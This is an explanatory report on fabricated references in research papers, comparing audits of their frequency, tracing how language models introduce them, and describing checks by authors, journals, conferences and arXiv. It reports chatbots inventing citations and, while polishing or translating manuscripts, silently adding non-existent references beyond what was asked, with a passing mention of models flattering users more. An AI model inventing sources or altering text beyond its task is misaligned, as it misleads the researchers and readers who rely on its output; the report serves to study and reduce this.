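In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and in 2025. Their software flagged every reference without a perfect match, typically 5 to 10 per paper, and they checked all of these by hand. They found no invented titles in the 2021 papers, but 13 of the 353 papers from 2025 (3.7%) had at least one. The 2025 rate ranged from under 2% to nearly 6% across the four conferences.

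The sample is small, so the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2% to 6.2%. The count includes references with rephrased titles, where a similar paper by the listed authors exists in the cited place. Nature would probably treat those references as valid. But Bienz and colleagues excluded references to websites and blogs because they could not prove that a page had never existed.

Other data suggest that the rate before ChatGPT was above zero. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues. Software flagged 2,530 references, and a team of 16 spent about a month verifying them by hand. They judged 739 to be invalid, and these appeared in 604 papers (1.07% of those checked). The rate was 1.61% in 2025, almost identical to *Nature*'s, but it had already averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024.

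Some of the earlier cases may also have come from AI, since the average includes two years after ChatGPT's release. But if papers in Nature's sample had the same background rate, more than half of the 65 might have had an invalid reference even without AI. Subtracting that rate would leave 0.72 percentage points, or about 50,000 of 7 million publications, so Nature's claim of "tens of thousands" would still hold. Bienz and colleagues found no cases in their 2021 proceedings, but if those were about as large as the 2025 proceedings, a true rate of up to roughly 1% could have produced that result by chance.

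### One conference, two results

GPTZero's list for NeurIPS 2025 had 53 affected papers out of 4,841 scanned, or 1.1%. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51 papers, which is about the same rate. Ansari also gives a 1% contamination rate. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026) reported a much higher rate, with about one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 having at least two references that were probably hallucinated. The same was true at USENIX Security, a computer security conference.

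Different definitions explain some of this gap. Russinovich and colleagues also counted real works with substantially wrong author lists, although they ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names. GPTZero published only cases it had confirmed, so its list was not a complete count. Some of the higher figure may also be false alarms, because it comes from RefChecker, which wrongly flagged about half of the good references in Badalova and Mayr's test. That test is a somewhat harsh guide, because it included warnings about minor details that the stricter definition excludes, and because requiring two bad references removes many papers with a single false alarm. The true share for NeurIPS is probably above 1%, but confirming 5% would require checking the RefChecker cases by hand.

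Denny and colleagues published a more conservative count in September 2026. They found 17 hallucinated references in papers from the 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, up from 3 at the 2025 meeting. The 17 references appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers. In the wider set of computing education papers they examined, software could not match 73,968 references to the computing association's records. They followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing education venue, so they could easily have missed fabricated references that cited other journals and conferences.

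### How an audit can count far too many

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* initially reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be resolved, which its author, İlter, took as evidence of widespread hallucination. He later repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and searched again by hand for anything unresolved. None of the 939 references he had originally called phantoms turned out to be fabricated, not even the 5.1% that the first version had classed as pure hallucinations.

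The new audit found that 13 of the 9,012 references it could check, or 0.14%, were fabricated. Nine were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no references. The first audit's software had produced hundreds of false alarms and missed all 13. An audit that counts every failed search as a fabrication can be wrong by a factor of 100.

Eleven of the 13 references were in two papers, so three or four of the 50 papers (6% or 8%) were affected. The 0.14% figure describes the same 13 references as a share of all references. Survey papers have very long reference lists, about 186 entries each here, so a low rate per reference can mean a much higher rate per paper.

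### The counts side by side

The last column shows whether each result is more likely to be too low or too high as a measure of references to works that don't exist.

| Count | Result and unit | Population | Definition | Validation | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 1.6% of papers | About 4,000 publications from five publishers, 2025 | Cited work does not seem to exist | Hand check of the top 100 | Too low |
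| The Lancet audit | 0.22% of papers in 2025 | 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | PMID leads elsewhere and title is in no index | 91% precision, recall unknown | Much too low |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 | 2.5 million papers in four collections, 2020 to 2025 | Unmatched titles above the earlier rate | Comparison with earlier years, some hand checks | Unclear |
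| *HalluCitation Matters* | 2.59% of papers in 2025 | 17,842 computational linguistics papers, 2024 and 2025 | No such work, or at least two key details false | Hand check of flagged papers | Too low |
| Bienz and colleagues | 3.7% of papers in 2025 | 353 high-performance computing papers, plus 2021 proceedings | Title not in the cited place, including rephrased titles | Hand check of all flags | Slightly too high, small sample |
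| Xu and colleagues | 1.61% of papers in 2025 | 56,381 AI and security papers, 2020 to 2025 | Title cannot be traced | Hand check of all flags | Unclear, includes older errors |
| GPTZero | 1.1% of papers | 4,841 NeurIPS papers, 2025 | Reference matches no source and looks AI-made | Company's own confirmation | Too low |
| Russinovich and colleagues | About 5% of papers, with two or more references | NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers, 2025 | No such work, or substantially wrong authors | Software with web search | Possibly too high |
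| Denny and colleagues | 2.3% of papers | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | No record found and some details provably false | Hand check of candidates | Too low |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 0.14% of references | 50 AI survey papers | Fabricated work or chimeric reference | Source files and hand check | Unclear, small sample |

Most of these counts stop at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. Badalova and Mayr report a later one from ACL 2026, where final checks found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. Newer models may reduce the problem. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a complete reference, and the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". But when Topaz and colleagues tested five models released in 2026 without web search,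 35.3% of the responses were fabricated. None of the counts in the table covers papers from the second half of 2026, so they can't show whether the rate has begun to fall.

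## How authors come to submit references that do not exist

Authors can pick up a fabricated reference at almost any stage of writing. A language model may invent one when they ask it to find literature, draft a passage, or format or polish a finished text. They may also copy one from another paper or buy a manuscript that already contains one. The published counts don't separate these routes, so the evidence about them comes from experiments and authors' accounts.

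### Asking a model for literature

The dental paper's reference to Cabanac's preprint as an article in *Nature* came from ChatGPT. Brett Duane, one of the paper's authors, told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used the chatbot to "help identify potentially relevant references" and had independently verified them all. But he said this one was "a corrupted citation" that slipped in during drafting.

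To measure how often such requests produce faulty references, Naser asked ten models to provide references without using web search. The requests covered structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. The share of references that failed his check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Many failures were near misses, so these figures are better for comparing models than for measuring how often they invent references outright.

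Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5-mini was far more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, which failed 45.3% of the time, but Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, at 48.8%. Most of the ten models were small and cheap, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

Naser asked for "recent and influential" works in some requests and "seminal and foundational" works in others. Every model did worse on the recent works. Overall, the failure rate was 74.1% for recent works and 55.0% for seminal ones. Both rates are higher than the 41.7% for his whole set of references, which can't be right if the figures cover the same references and use the same scoring. The direction of the difference is therefore more trustworthy than its size. That direction makes sense because recent papers have had less time to appear in the text that models learn from.

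The real works that the models named were mostly well known. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,133, depending on the model. So a chatbot without search is most reliable for papers that a specialist probably already knows.

Naser also found that a work was more likely to be real if it appeared in several answers. Works cited by at least three models were real 95.6% of the time, and works that one model gave in at least two of three attempts were real 88.9% of the time. An author still has to look up each work, but can start with those that several models cited.

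### Having a model draft the text

An author can also ask for a whole passage complete with references, as Linardon and colleagues did in the 2025 experiment. They asked GPT-4o for a general overview and a specialised review for each of three mental health disorders, and it fabricated nearly 20% of the 176 references.

The fabrication rate depended heavily on the subject. According to Naser's summary of the study, it was 6% for major depressive disorder and 28 to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. PsyPost's *Study finds nearly two thirds of AI generated citations are fabricated* reports that 46% of the references in the specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating were fabricated, compared with 17% in the general overview. Only 29% of the real references on body dysmorphic disorder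 were free of errors.

These comparisons involve few references. If the six reviews had equally long reference lists, each had about 29 references, so 46% and 17% would mean about 13 and 5 fabricated ones. The model is also old. But this experiment and Naser's both found more errors where the model had less text to learn from.

Asking a model to draft a passage is probably riskier than asking it for a reading list. When someone asks for important papers on depression, the model can choose works that appeared many times in its training data. In a drafted passage, the claim usually comes first, and the model then has to supply a reference that fits it. The right paper may be obscure or may not exist.

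### Formatting or converting a reference list

Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, and Tay reports that 41.5% of them copy and paste BibTeX entries without checking. This is fairly safe if the entry comes from a publisher's website, but much less safe if a model wrote it.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models on 931 papers. Although the models had web search, only 50.9% of the reference entries they produced were correct in every field. The papers included highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, little-cited ones, and recent ones from 2025 and 2026. The share of correct fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for the recent papers than for the highly cited ones.

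Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they can search. Gaps in the search results are also part of the explanation. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026, although its training data ended before both.

A model asked to format a reference to a named paper is more likely to get details wrong than to invent a work. However, Naddaf and Quill describe how rushed authors can have a model format their whole reference list without noticing that it has reworded references, changed DOIs or added invented entries. The journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary whose references Microsoft's Copilot had formatted.

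To reduce these errors, Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib, which fetches records through software from the free reference manager Zotero and uses Crossref as a fallback. When the models revised their entries against these records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same tool to build part of their answer key. Revising in a separate step made correct details wrong in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and used the tool in a single step.

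Instead of using a model, an author can import the publisher's record directly into a reference manager, so the only mistakes left are those in the record itself.

### Polishing or translating a finished text

Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, studies AI and knew that chatbots invent references, but still almost published one. Topaz checked all the references while using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one of them. The chatbot had added a reference to a work that didn't exist, and Topaz's checks had missed it. If the chatbot added it in a late round, an earlier check could not have caught it. Topaz said this experience led to the idea for the audit.

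The psychologist Atallah had a similar problem with a paper that took five years to write. Atallah told Retraction Watch that the sources were safe in an online reference manager, but that each refinement of the draft added hallucinated ones. Atallah deleted some and kept others to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find, then accidentally submitted the wrong draft. A reference manager can't prevent this if a chatbot can change the manuscript's reference list without changing the library.

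A chatbot that polishes a manuscript often writes out the whole text again, whereas a spelling checker changes only the words it marks. The chatbot can therefore alter references or add new ones. Translation carries the same risk. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented how the problem arose, for example from using a translation tool.

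One of Naser's results seems to contradict these accounts. As a control, he asked the models the same questions without requesting references, and his software found none in any of the 3,030 answers. He concludes that models fabricate references because users request them.

But this control is weak evidence about polishing, because none of the models received a manuscript full of references to edit, and such a text may itself lead a model to add more. The software also applied a stricter rule to these answers, counting a reference only if it found at least two of the following: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. It would not have counted a bare "Smith (2019)".

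### Copying a reference or buying the paper

The nonexistent work attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva had 43 citations in Google Scholar when Tay wrote about it. Forty-three sets of authors, or their chatbots, are very unlikely to have invented the same work independently, so most of them must have copied the reference. Each of them would have caught the error by trying to open the cited work. Better language models would not have prevented the copying, because authors can copy an old fabrication without using AI.

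Someone who buys a manuscript from a paper mill may never look at the reference list, so advice to authors is of little use in such cases. A hallucinated reference can be a sign that the whole paper is fabricated, according to Naddaf and Quill, but nobody knows what share of fabricated references comes from mills. Topaz told 林 that mills and AI both increased the number of fabricated references and that journals published them because they lacked effective checks.

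### How often current models invent references

The Retraction Watch headline of 28 November 2026, that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", most likely refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford study from 2 November by Queen and Zou (2026). The study was in the news that week; Губайловский covered it on 24 November in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more").

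Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings came from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of the references in short literature reviews. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 "rarely output fabricated citations", though some models still fabricate them. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the leading models' fabrication rate is at or near zero.

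Queen and Zou therefore classify the 2023 finding as "expired", which means the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the label would still apply if models typically invented one reference in ten. Queen and Zou classify hallucinations in niche domains as only weakened, and GPT-4o did worst on those subjects in Linardon's experiment.

The tests below gave very different results, and none comes from a company that makes the models. In an early one, Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) found that web search had not made GPT-4o reliable.

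| Test | Models or tools | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist Writing Every Day | GPT-4o with web search, April 2025 | Supply references | At least a third not real |
| Topaz and colleagues | Five models released in 2026, without search | Supply the reference removed from a published passage | 35.3% of responses fabricated |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search | Write the entry for a named paper | 1.8% of details fabricated |
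| Tay | Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools | Report on the literature | None of 100 references fabricated |
| Queen and Zou | 20 models, the newest from September 2026 | Write a short literature review | Fabrication rare in recent models |

The difference in tasks may explain why the result from Topaz and colleagues seems to conflict with Queen and Zou's. A model writing a literature review can pick works it knows well, but a model filling a gap in a published passage has to find a work for one particular claim. Most of those passages had originally contained a fabricated reference, so a suitable paper may not have existed, and the best answer would often have been to say so. The newest models might also do better on this task than the five that Topaz and colleagues tested.

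Authors who ask a leading model for the main papers on a subject now run a small risk of getting a made-up reference. The risk is larger when they ask for a reference to support a sentence they have already written, especially if the model isn't using search.

With search, much depends on who writes the reference. An ordinary chatbot reads the search results and then writes the reference itself. Tay describes a safer design, which many academic search tools appear to use in some form:

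1. The tool retrieves records from an index of real papers and gives each a label, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model writes its answer and puts these labels where the references should go.
3. A program checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.
4. The program replaces each label with the reference from the record.

The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it can't invent one. It can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, and if the index lists a work that doesn't exist, the tool may cite it.

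Tay tested this with 50 references from Consensus and 50 from Undermind. Checking software matched 93 of them, 14 with minor errors, and flagged seven as suspicious. Tay looked up the seven by hand, and all were real. With a sample of 100, the true rate of fabrication could still be as high as about 3%. Two 2024 studies that Tay cites also found few or no fabricated references from such tools.

The headline is roughly right for leading models writing a general review and for well-designed search tools, but too optimistic for narrow subjects and for the older or smaller models that many people still use. It also doesn't imply that fabricated references are disappearing from published papers.

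### Why published cases can rise while models improve

The number of fabricated references in print depends on more than the models' accuracy:

fabricated references published = papers × share that use a model for references × references supplied per paper × share fabricated × share that nobody catches

The number of fabricated references in print can rise even when models fabricate a smaller share of the references they supply, if authors take more references from models and authors and editors miss more of the fabrications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2% of papers authors once took five references from a model, that 40% of these were fabricated, and that authors and editors missed 10% of the fabrications. Out of 10,000 papers, that gives 40 fabricated references in print. If authors now take ten references from a model in 10% of papers, 10% of these are fabricated, and authors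 and editors miss 30% of the fabrications, the number rises to 300.

AI use has grown, and Zhao and colleagues found that non-existent references rose especially sharply in fields that took up AI quickly. More fabrications may also go unnoticed as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts altogether once AI is right often enough.

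Spot checks also become less effective as models fabricate fewer references. If 40% of a model's references are fabricated, an author who looks up five at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one bad one, and will probably then check the rest. If only 2% are fabricated, that chance falls to about 10%, but a list of 50 references still has a 64% chance of containing at least one fabrication. An author who checks five and finds nothing wrong has acted fairly sensibly, but may well still publish a fabricated reference.

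Publication also takes time, usually 100 to 200 days from submission for a biomedical paper, according to Topaz. A paper submitted on 1 October 2026, written with help from the newest models, would come out between January and April 2027. As an example of how far journals can lag behind, Turner cites an article on AI and student assessments that was published in April 2026 but tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

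Delay can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3.5 had the highest fabrication rate in Walters and Wilder's test, and papers written with its help mostly came out in 2023 and 2024. If only model accuracy and delay mattered, the rate of fabricated references in published papers should have peaked around then, but it was still rising in early 2026. Wider use, less checking or both must have outweighed the improvement in model accuracy.

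The rate of fabricated references in papers may start to fall once most authors use models that seldom fabricate, or tools that copy references from records. The drop should appear first in preprints because they come out soonest. Fabricated references that authors copy from older papers will take longer to disappear.

### What authors can do before they submit

The experiments and the authors' accounts suggest a procedure that covers every route except the paper mill:

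1. **Take each reference from a record.** Import it into a reference manager from PubMed, Crossref or the publisher's page, and let the manager produce the list. If a chatbot suggests a work, find that work in a database and import the database's record instead of the chatbot's version.
2. **Open every cited work** and read enough to confirm that it supports the sentence. This applies equally to references from other papers' lists.
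3. **Keep the reference list away from the chatbot.** Give it only the text to polish or translate, then compare the references in the text with those in the previous version. Any new one needs the same treatment as in the first two steps.
4. **Run a checker on the exact file** that will go to the journal, after the last AI edit, and look up by hand whatever it flags.

The second step takes the longest and matters most, because no database match can replace it. It may take a day for a paper with 50 references, though an author who has read the works while writing will need much less time.

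Tay lists more than half a dozen reference checkers. They all work in much the same way, by comparing the author's reference list with sources such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Some run on the author's own computer, so a confidential manuscript doesn't have to leave it.

CheckIfExist is free and open-source, and checks one reference or several at a time. In Badalova and Mayr's test, it missed few problems but wrongly flagged about half of the good references. An author who has opened all the cited works can dismiss these false alarms quickly. CheckIfExist can also wrongly pass a fabricated reference if one of its databases contains an entry for the nonexistent work.

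Cabanac helped develop bibCheck with the French research agency CNRS, which offers it free to its own scientists. The tool checks whether a cited work exists and whether a journal has retracted it, which an author could easily overlook. It can't detect later retractions, so a paper that spends months in review needs another check before publication.

Scholar Sidekick, the service Tay used, looks up a reference's DOI or other identifier and compares mainly the title, first author, year and journal with the record. A reference with the right first author but invented co-authors, one of the most common errors models make, could therefore pass. If a reference has no identifier, the software can search only by title, which caused several of Tay's seven false alarms. Another occurred because the title "Cite Unseen" had been shortened to "Unseen" when it was exported.

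All three can pass a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim it is cited for. SemanticCite, a newer tool, is designed to find such cases by comparing the claim with the full text of the cited work and rating it as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. The author has to supply the full text of any paper behind a paywall. The rating may be wrong, so the author should read the relevant passage before accepting it.

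## How publishers, conferences and preprint servers screen submissions

If authors don't check their references, that work falls to whoever receives the paper. A journal that finds a fabricated reference at submission can act before reviewers spend time on the paper or readers rely on it. Topaz's team therefore recommends automated reference checks before peer review, according to The Decoder.

### From the uploaded file to a decision

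The journal's software first has to extract the reference list from the manuscript, which is the only source at this stage. No copy editor has yet added missing DOIs. A journal could avoid the errors that come from reading a PDF by asking for the author's bibliography file. Zhao and colleagues could take references directly from such files for the 60.9% of arXiv papers whose authors had submitted them in LaTeX, a typesetting system.

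The software then tries to match each reference to a real work. Most tools search databases and the web, but Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy* (RIPE), uses the plagiarism detector iThenticate. Naddaf and Quill report that she has it flag references that match published bibliographies only partly or in an unusual way, then checks those by hand. This presumably works because other papers have usually already cited a real work in nearly the same words. The method could flag a real work that nobody has cited yet, and miss a fabricated reference that several authors have already copied.

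The journal also has to decide how large a mismatch must be before staff check the reference. Suppose a journal gets 100 manuscripts a month with 60 references each. If the software wrongly flags 1% of the good references, staff have about 60 false alarms to check each month, which takes five hours at five minutes each. At 28%, the lowest rate among the five open tools that Badalova and Mayr tested, they would have about 1,700 false alarms and 140 hours of work. A higher threshold saves time but lets more fabricated references through.

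A person then checks the flagged references. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that simple tools for finding hallucinated references can produce false positives. A journal that relied on the software alone could reject papers whose references are real.

If the checker can't find the work, the editor can ask the author for a copy, but the reply also needs checking. When Retraction Watch asked the psychologist Atallah about the untraceable references in the paper on bowel surgery, Atallah sent a new list of 21 sources, of which the reporters could verify only four. A third list, with 25 sources, appeared to be entirely real. A real replacement still doesn't show that the author had read any source for the claim when writing it.

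Finally, the editor accepts a correction, returns the paper for revision or rejects it.

### What journals and publishers do

Johnston rejected 25% of some 100 submissions to RIPE in January 2026 because of fake references. With so few papers, the underlying rate could be from about 18% to 34%, and rates at other journals may be very different. Still, 25% is plausible for the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The 23-point rise was presumably in SSRN, the social science collection, which had by far the highest share of references that were hallucinated.

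Frontiers, an open-access publisher in Lausanne, has built its own AI tool to check manuscripts when they arrive. The tool flags potential reference problems in about 5% of them. This figure isn't comparable with Johnston's, because it includes references to irrelevant or retracted works, and because some flags turn out to be harmless, as Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at Frontiers, told Naddaf and Quill. Johnston checked the suspicious references before rejecting anything.

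IOP Publishing, a physics publisher in Bristol, uses Veracity to screen submissions to all the journals it owns. Other journals may soon get the tool through ScholarOne Manuscripts, which many journals use to receive papers. Grounded AI announced on 29 September 2026 that it would build Veracity into that system. According to Hansen (2026), in *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*, editors will see the results alongside ScholarOne's other integrity checks, before peer review begins. The tool will flag retracted works, wrong metadata and sources that are hard to verify. It will also assess whether a cited work supports the claim, but will probably make more mistakes on that task.

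Springer Nature describes its checks on its *Research Integrity* page, which includes figures for the first half of 2026. Automated checks run before a paper reaches an editor and can cover duplicate submissions, irrelevant references, retracted references and odd phrases, and a person verifies the decisions. The examples don't include references to nonexistent works, and Graf told Retraction Watch that the company was "actively exploring" how to detect them. In April 2025, Springer Nature announced a tool for detecting irrelevant references, but it may not help much because fabricated references usually fit the paper's subject well.

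Elsevier, Sage, Taylor & Francis and Wiley, like Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. The 65 papers that Nature confirmed had passed through these five publishers' checks, so the checks clearly miss some cases. Publishers also differ in what they do when they find one:

| Journal, publisher or conference | What happens to the submission |
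|---|---|
| RIPE | The editor rejects it, and the authors may not resubmit the work |
| Springer Nature | The publisher withdraws it |
| Sage and Taylor & Francis | They may reject it, or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct |
| Wiley | The publisher may ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| ICLR 2026, an AI conference | The conference rejected it |

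Taylor & Francis publishes RIPE, so an author could be allowed to revise a paper at one of its journals and be barred from resubmitting at another. A revision seems fair if one reference in 60 is false and the author can explain how it got there. But an editor who requests a revision also shows a dishonest author which references to replace, so the editor should check the whole new list, not only the entries that failed.

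### ICLR 2026 and the cost of false alarms

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) worked with GPTZero to screen submissions to its 2026 meeting. Alex Cui, the company's co-founder, told Naddaf and Quill that its software searched databases and the web for more than 700,000 cited works and flagged 9,000 references for people to check. The problems it flagged included unknown titles, broken DOIs and works credited to people who had nothing to do with them. The conference's programme chairs said that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. They rejected every manuscript in which they found a hallucinated reference, but declined to say how many they rejected.

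The 9,000 flags are 1.3% of the references. Even if all of them had been false alarms, the software would have passed nearly 99% of the good references, a far higher share than the open tools passed in Badalova and Mayr's test. But at five minutes each, checking all 9,000 would take one person 750 hours, or almost 19 weeks of full-time work.

Even software that rarely flags a good reference can raise many false alarms, because nearly all references are good. Suppose that 500 of the 700,000 references were fabricated and that the software caught them all. The other 8,500 flags would then be false alarms. The software would have correctly passed about 98.8% of the good references, but 94% of its flags would have been wrong. If 5,000 references were fabricated and it caught them all, 44% of its flags would have been wrong. Nobody outside the conference can tell which case is closer to the truth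 without knowing how many papers were rejected.

Screening software can put many honest authors under suspicion even if it rarely flags a good reference, because one flag casts doubt on the whole manuscript. If each manuscript had 40 references, the 700,000 references came from 17,500 manuscripts. Software that flagged one good reference in 1,000 would wrongly flag nearly 700 of these manuscripts. Only 280 would contain a fabricated reference if the rate were 1.6%, as in Nature's sample. A conference that rejected every flagged manuscript would therefore reject more than twice as many honest papers as faulty ones.

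The chairs counted about 1,000 flagged manuscripts, with an average of nine flags each. If 9,000 false alarms had been scattered at random over the 17,500 manuscripts, they would have hit about 7,000 of them. Some of the flagged manuscripts probably had very bad reference lists, or lists in a style that the software couldn't read. The figures of 9,000 flags and 1,000 manuscripts also come from different people, so the chairs may have counted only the manuscripts that still looked suspicious after the hand checks.

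### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv's moderators screen papers before they go online. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's computer science section, announced on the social media site X that authors could lose access for a year if they had not checked what a language model wrote for them. The first post, which GPTZero (2026) reproduces, cites arXiv's code of conduct. Each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, however they produced it.

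According to 404 Media, a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Dietterich's examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model, such as an offer to change a summary or a reminder to replace invented data with real numbers.

Tay points out that Dietterich set out the rule in a thread on X, not on a formal page of the arXiv site. But Dietterich also explained it in an interview for Nature's news story *Researchers who use hallucinated references to face arXiv ban* (2026), and arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, discussed it with CERN Courier (2026) in July. According to both, arXiv already had rules against such content. Dietterich said that arXiv had only recently standardised the penalties for misuse of AI and was publicising them as a deterrent.

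Dietterich and Sigurðsson describe what happens after the ban differently. Dietterich wrote that authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it. Sigurðsson said that authors could ask for reinstatement after a year, and that arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. arXiv typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. Sigurðsson's account is much milder, and it may be the better guide to practice because it is later and more detailed.

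arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file complaints about papers that are already online. AI Directory, a website about AI tools, reports that a moderator and a section chair both have to confirm the problem before arXiv imposes a ban. Authors can appeal.

A leftover chatbot comment is almost conclusive evidence of AI use. A fabricated reference is weaker evidence, since the author may have copied it, but it suggests that nobody opened the cited work. Dietterich argues that authors who miss something so easy to check have probably missed other things.

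arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible. ScienceAlert objects that it would be harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of people because one of them put a hallucinated reference in their own part of the paper. Specialists in such teams have to trust each other's work. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that for a team of thousands, arXiv would not suspend everyone. It would leave the main penalty to the collaboration, which would have to identify the person who posted the paper without clearance. arXiv would watch that person's submissions closely and might suspend them too. It also exempts people who never agreed to be authors. In several cases, researchers outside a collaboration had added its name to their paper without telling it. That leaves ordinary papers with five or ten authors, where one careless person can still get everyone banned.

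Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the rule consistently. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal. If they pursue only a few cases to save time, authors will have little reason to fear the penalty.

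The submission figures support his view. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If 1.6% of them had a fabricated reference, as in Nature's sample, that would be about 670 papers in one month. A penalty can deter authors even if some escape it, especially if it is severe, but the risk of being caught has to be large enough for them to notice.

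Natalie Khalil, who founded the AI peer-review company Reviewer3, told Nature that banned researchers would carry on elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason to let them post irresponsible work on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together. The ban can protect arXiv's readers even if it doesn't reduce the number of fabricated references in the literature as a whole.

How much bans help arXiv depends partly on how many people produce the low-quality AI content. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature of "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of it. If so, a few hundred bans could remove a lot of it. Zhao and colleagues found hallucinated references spread thinly over many papers, but this would conflict with Nosek's account only if the papers also came from many different authors, since one prolific author can write many papers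 with a single bad reference in each.

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills, welcomes the ban as a measure mainly against mills. But it may harm the mills less than their customers, because the buyer is named on the paper and gets banned, while the mill can sell the next paper to someone else.

### Why arXiv doesn't check every reference

Moderators already have more work than they can easily handle. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv introduced a stricter limit on submissions per author, partly to give itself time to improve its moderation tools. The limit is two papers a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026).

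澎湃新闻 also reports that nearly 300 volunteers moderate about 1,000 papers a day, and that almost 4,000 papers were waiting in October. The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit had about 30 references each, so 1,000 papers would contain about 30,000 references. If software flagged 1.3% of them, as at ICLR, the moderators would have to check about 390 references a day by hand. At five minutes each, that would take about 32 hours a day, not counting appeals.

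Khalil suggests that preprint servers use more tools to verify references, metadata and code. Dietterich said in October that arXiv was testing moderation techniques based on language models, but was still far from using them. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools exist, but arXiv has to test each one and build it into its systems, by which time changes in AI models and authors' habits may have made it obsolete. This objection is stronger against tools that look for the style of AI writing than against database lookups, because a nonexistent work will be missing from the database whichever model invented it.

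### How many fabricated references get through

To test arXiv's moderation, Zhao and colleagues, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, examined 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation.

That is a better result than it may seem, because moderators weren't trying to audit reference lists. If rejected and accepted papers have equally long lists, the two figures imply that moderators stopped 21% of the hallucinated references by rejecting only about 6% of the manuscripts. Presumably they rejected papers for other faults that tended to accompany bad references. These figures predate the ban, so 78.8% is a baseline for judging its effect.

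Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked the versions that journals later published. They found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Journals' reference checks removed at most the other 14.7%, since authors may have cut some of those references themselves while revising.

The 85.3% may still somewhat overstate the share of fabricated references that stayed in, because some unmatched references cite real works and a journal has no reason to remove those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the unmatched references cited real works and that 98% of those stayed in. An overall figure of 85.3% would then mean that about 73% of the fabricated ones stayed in, which would still be a poor result for the journals.

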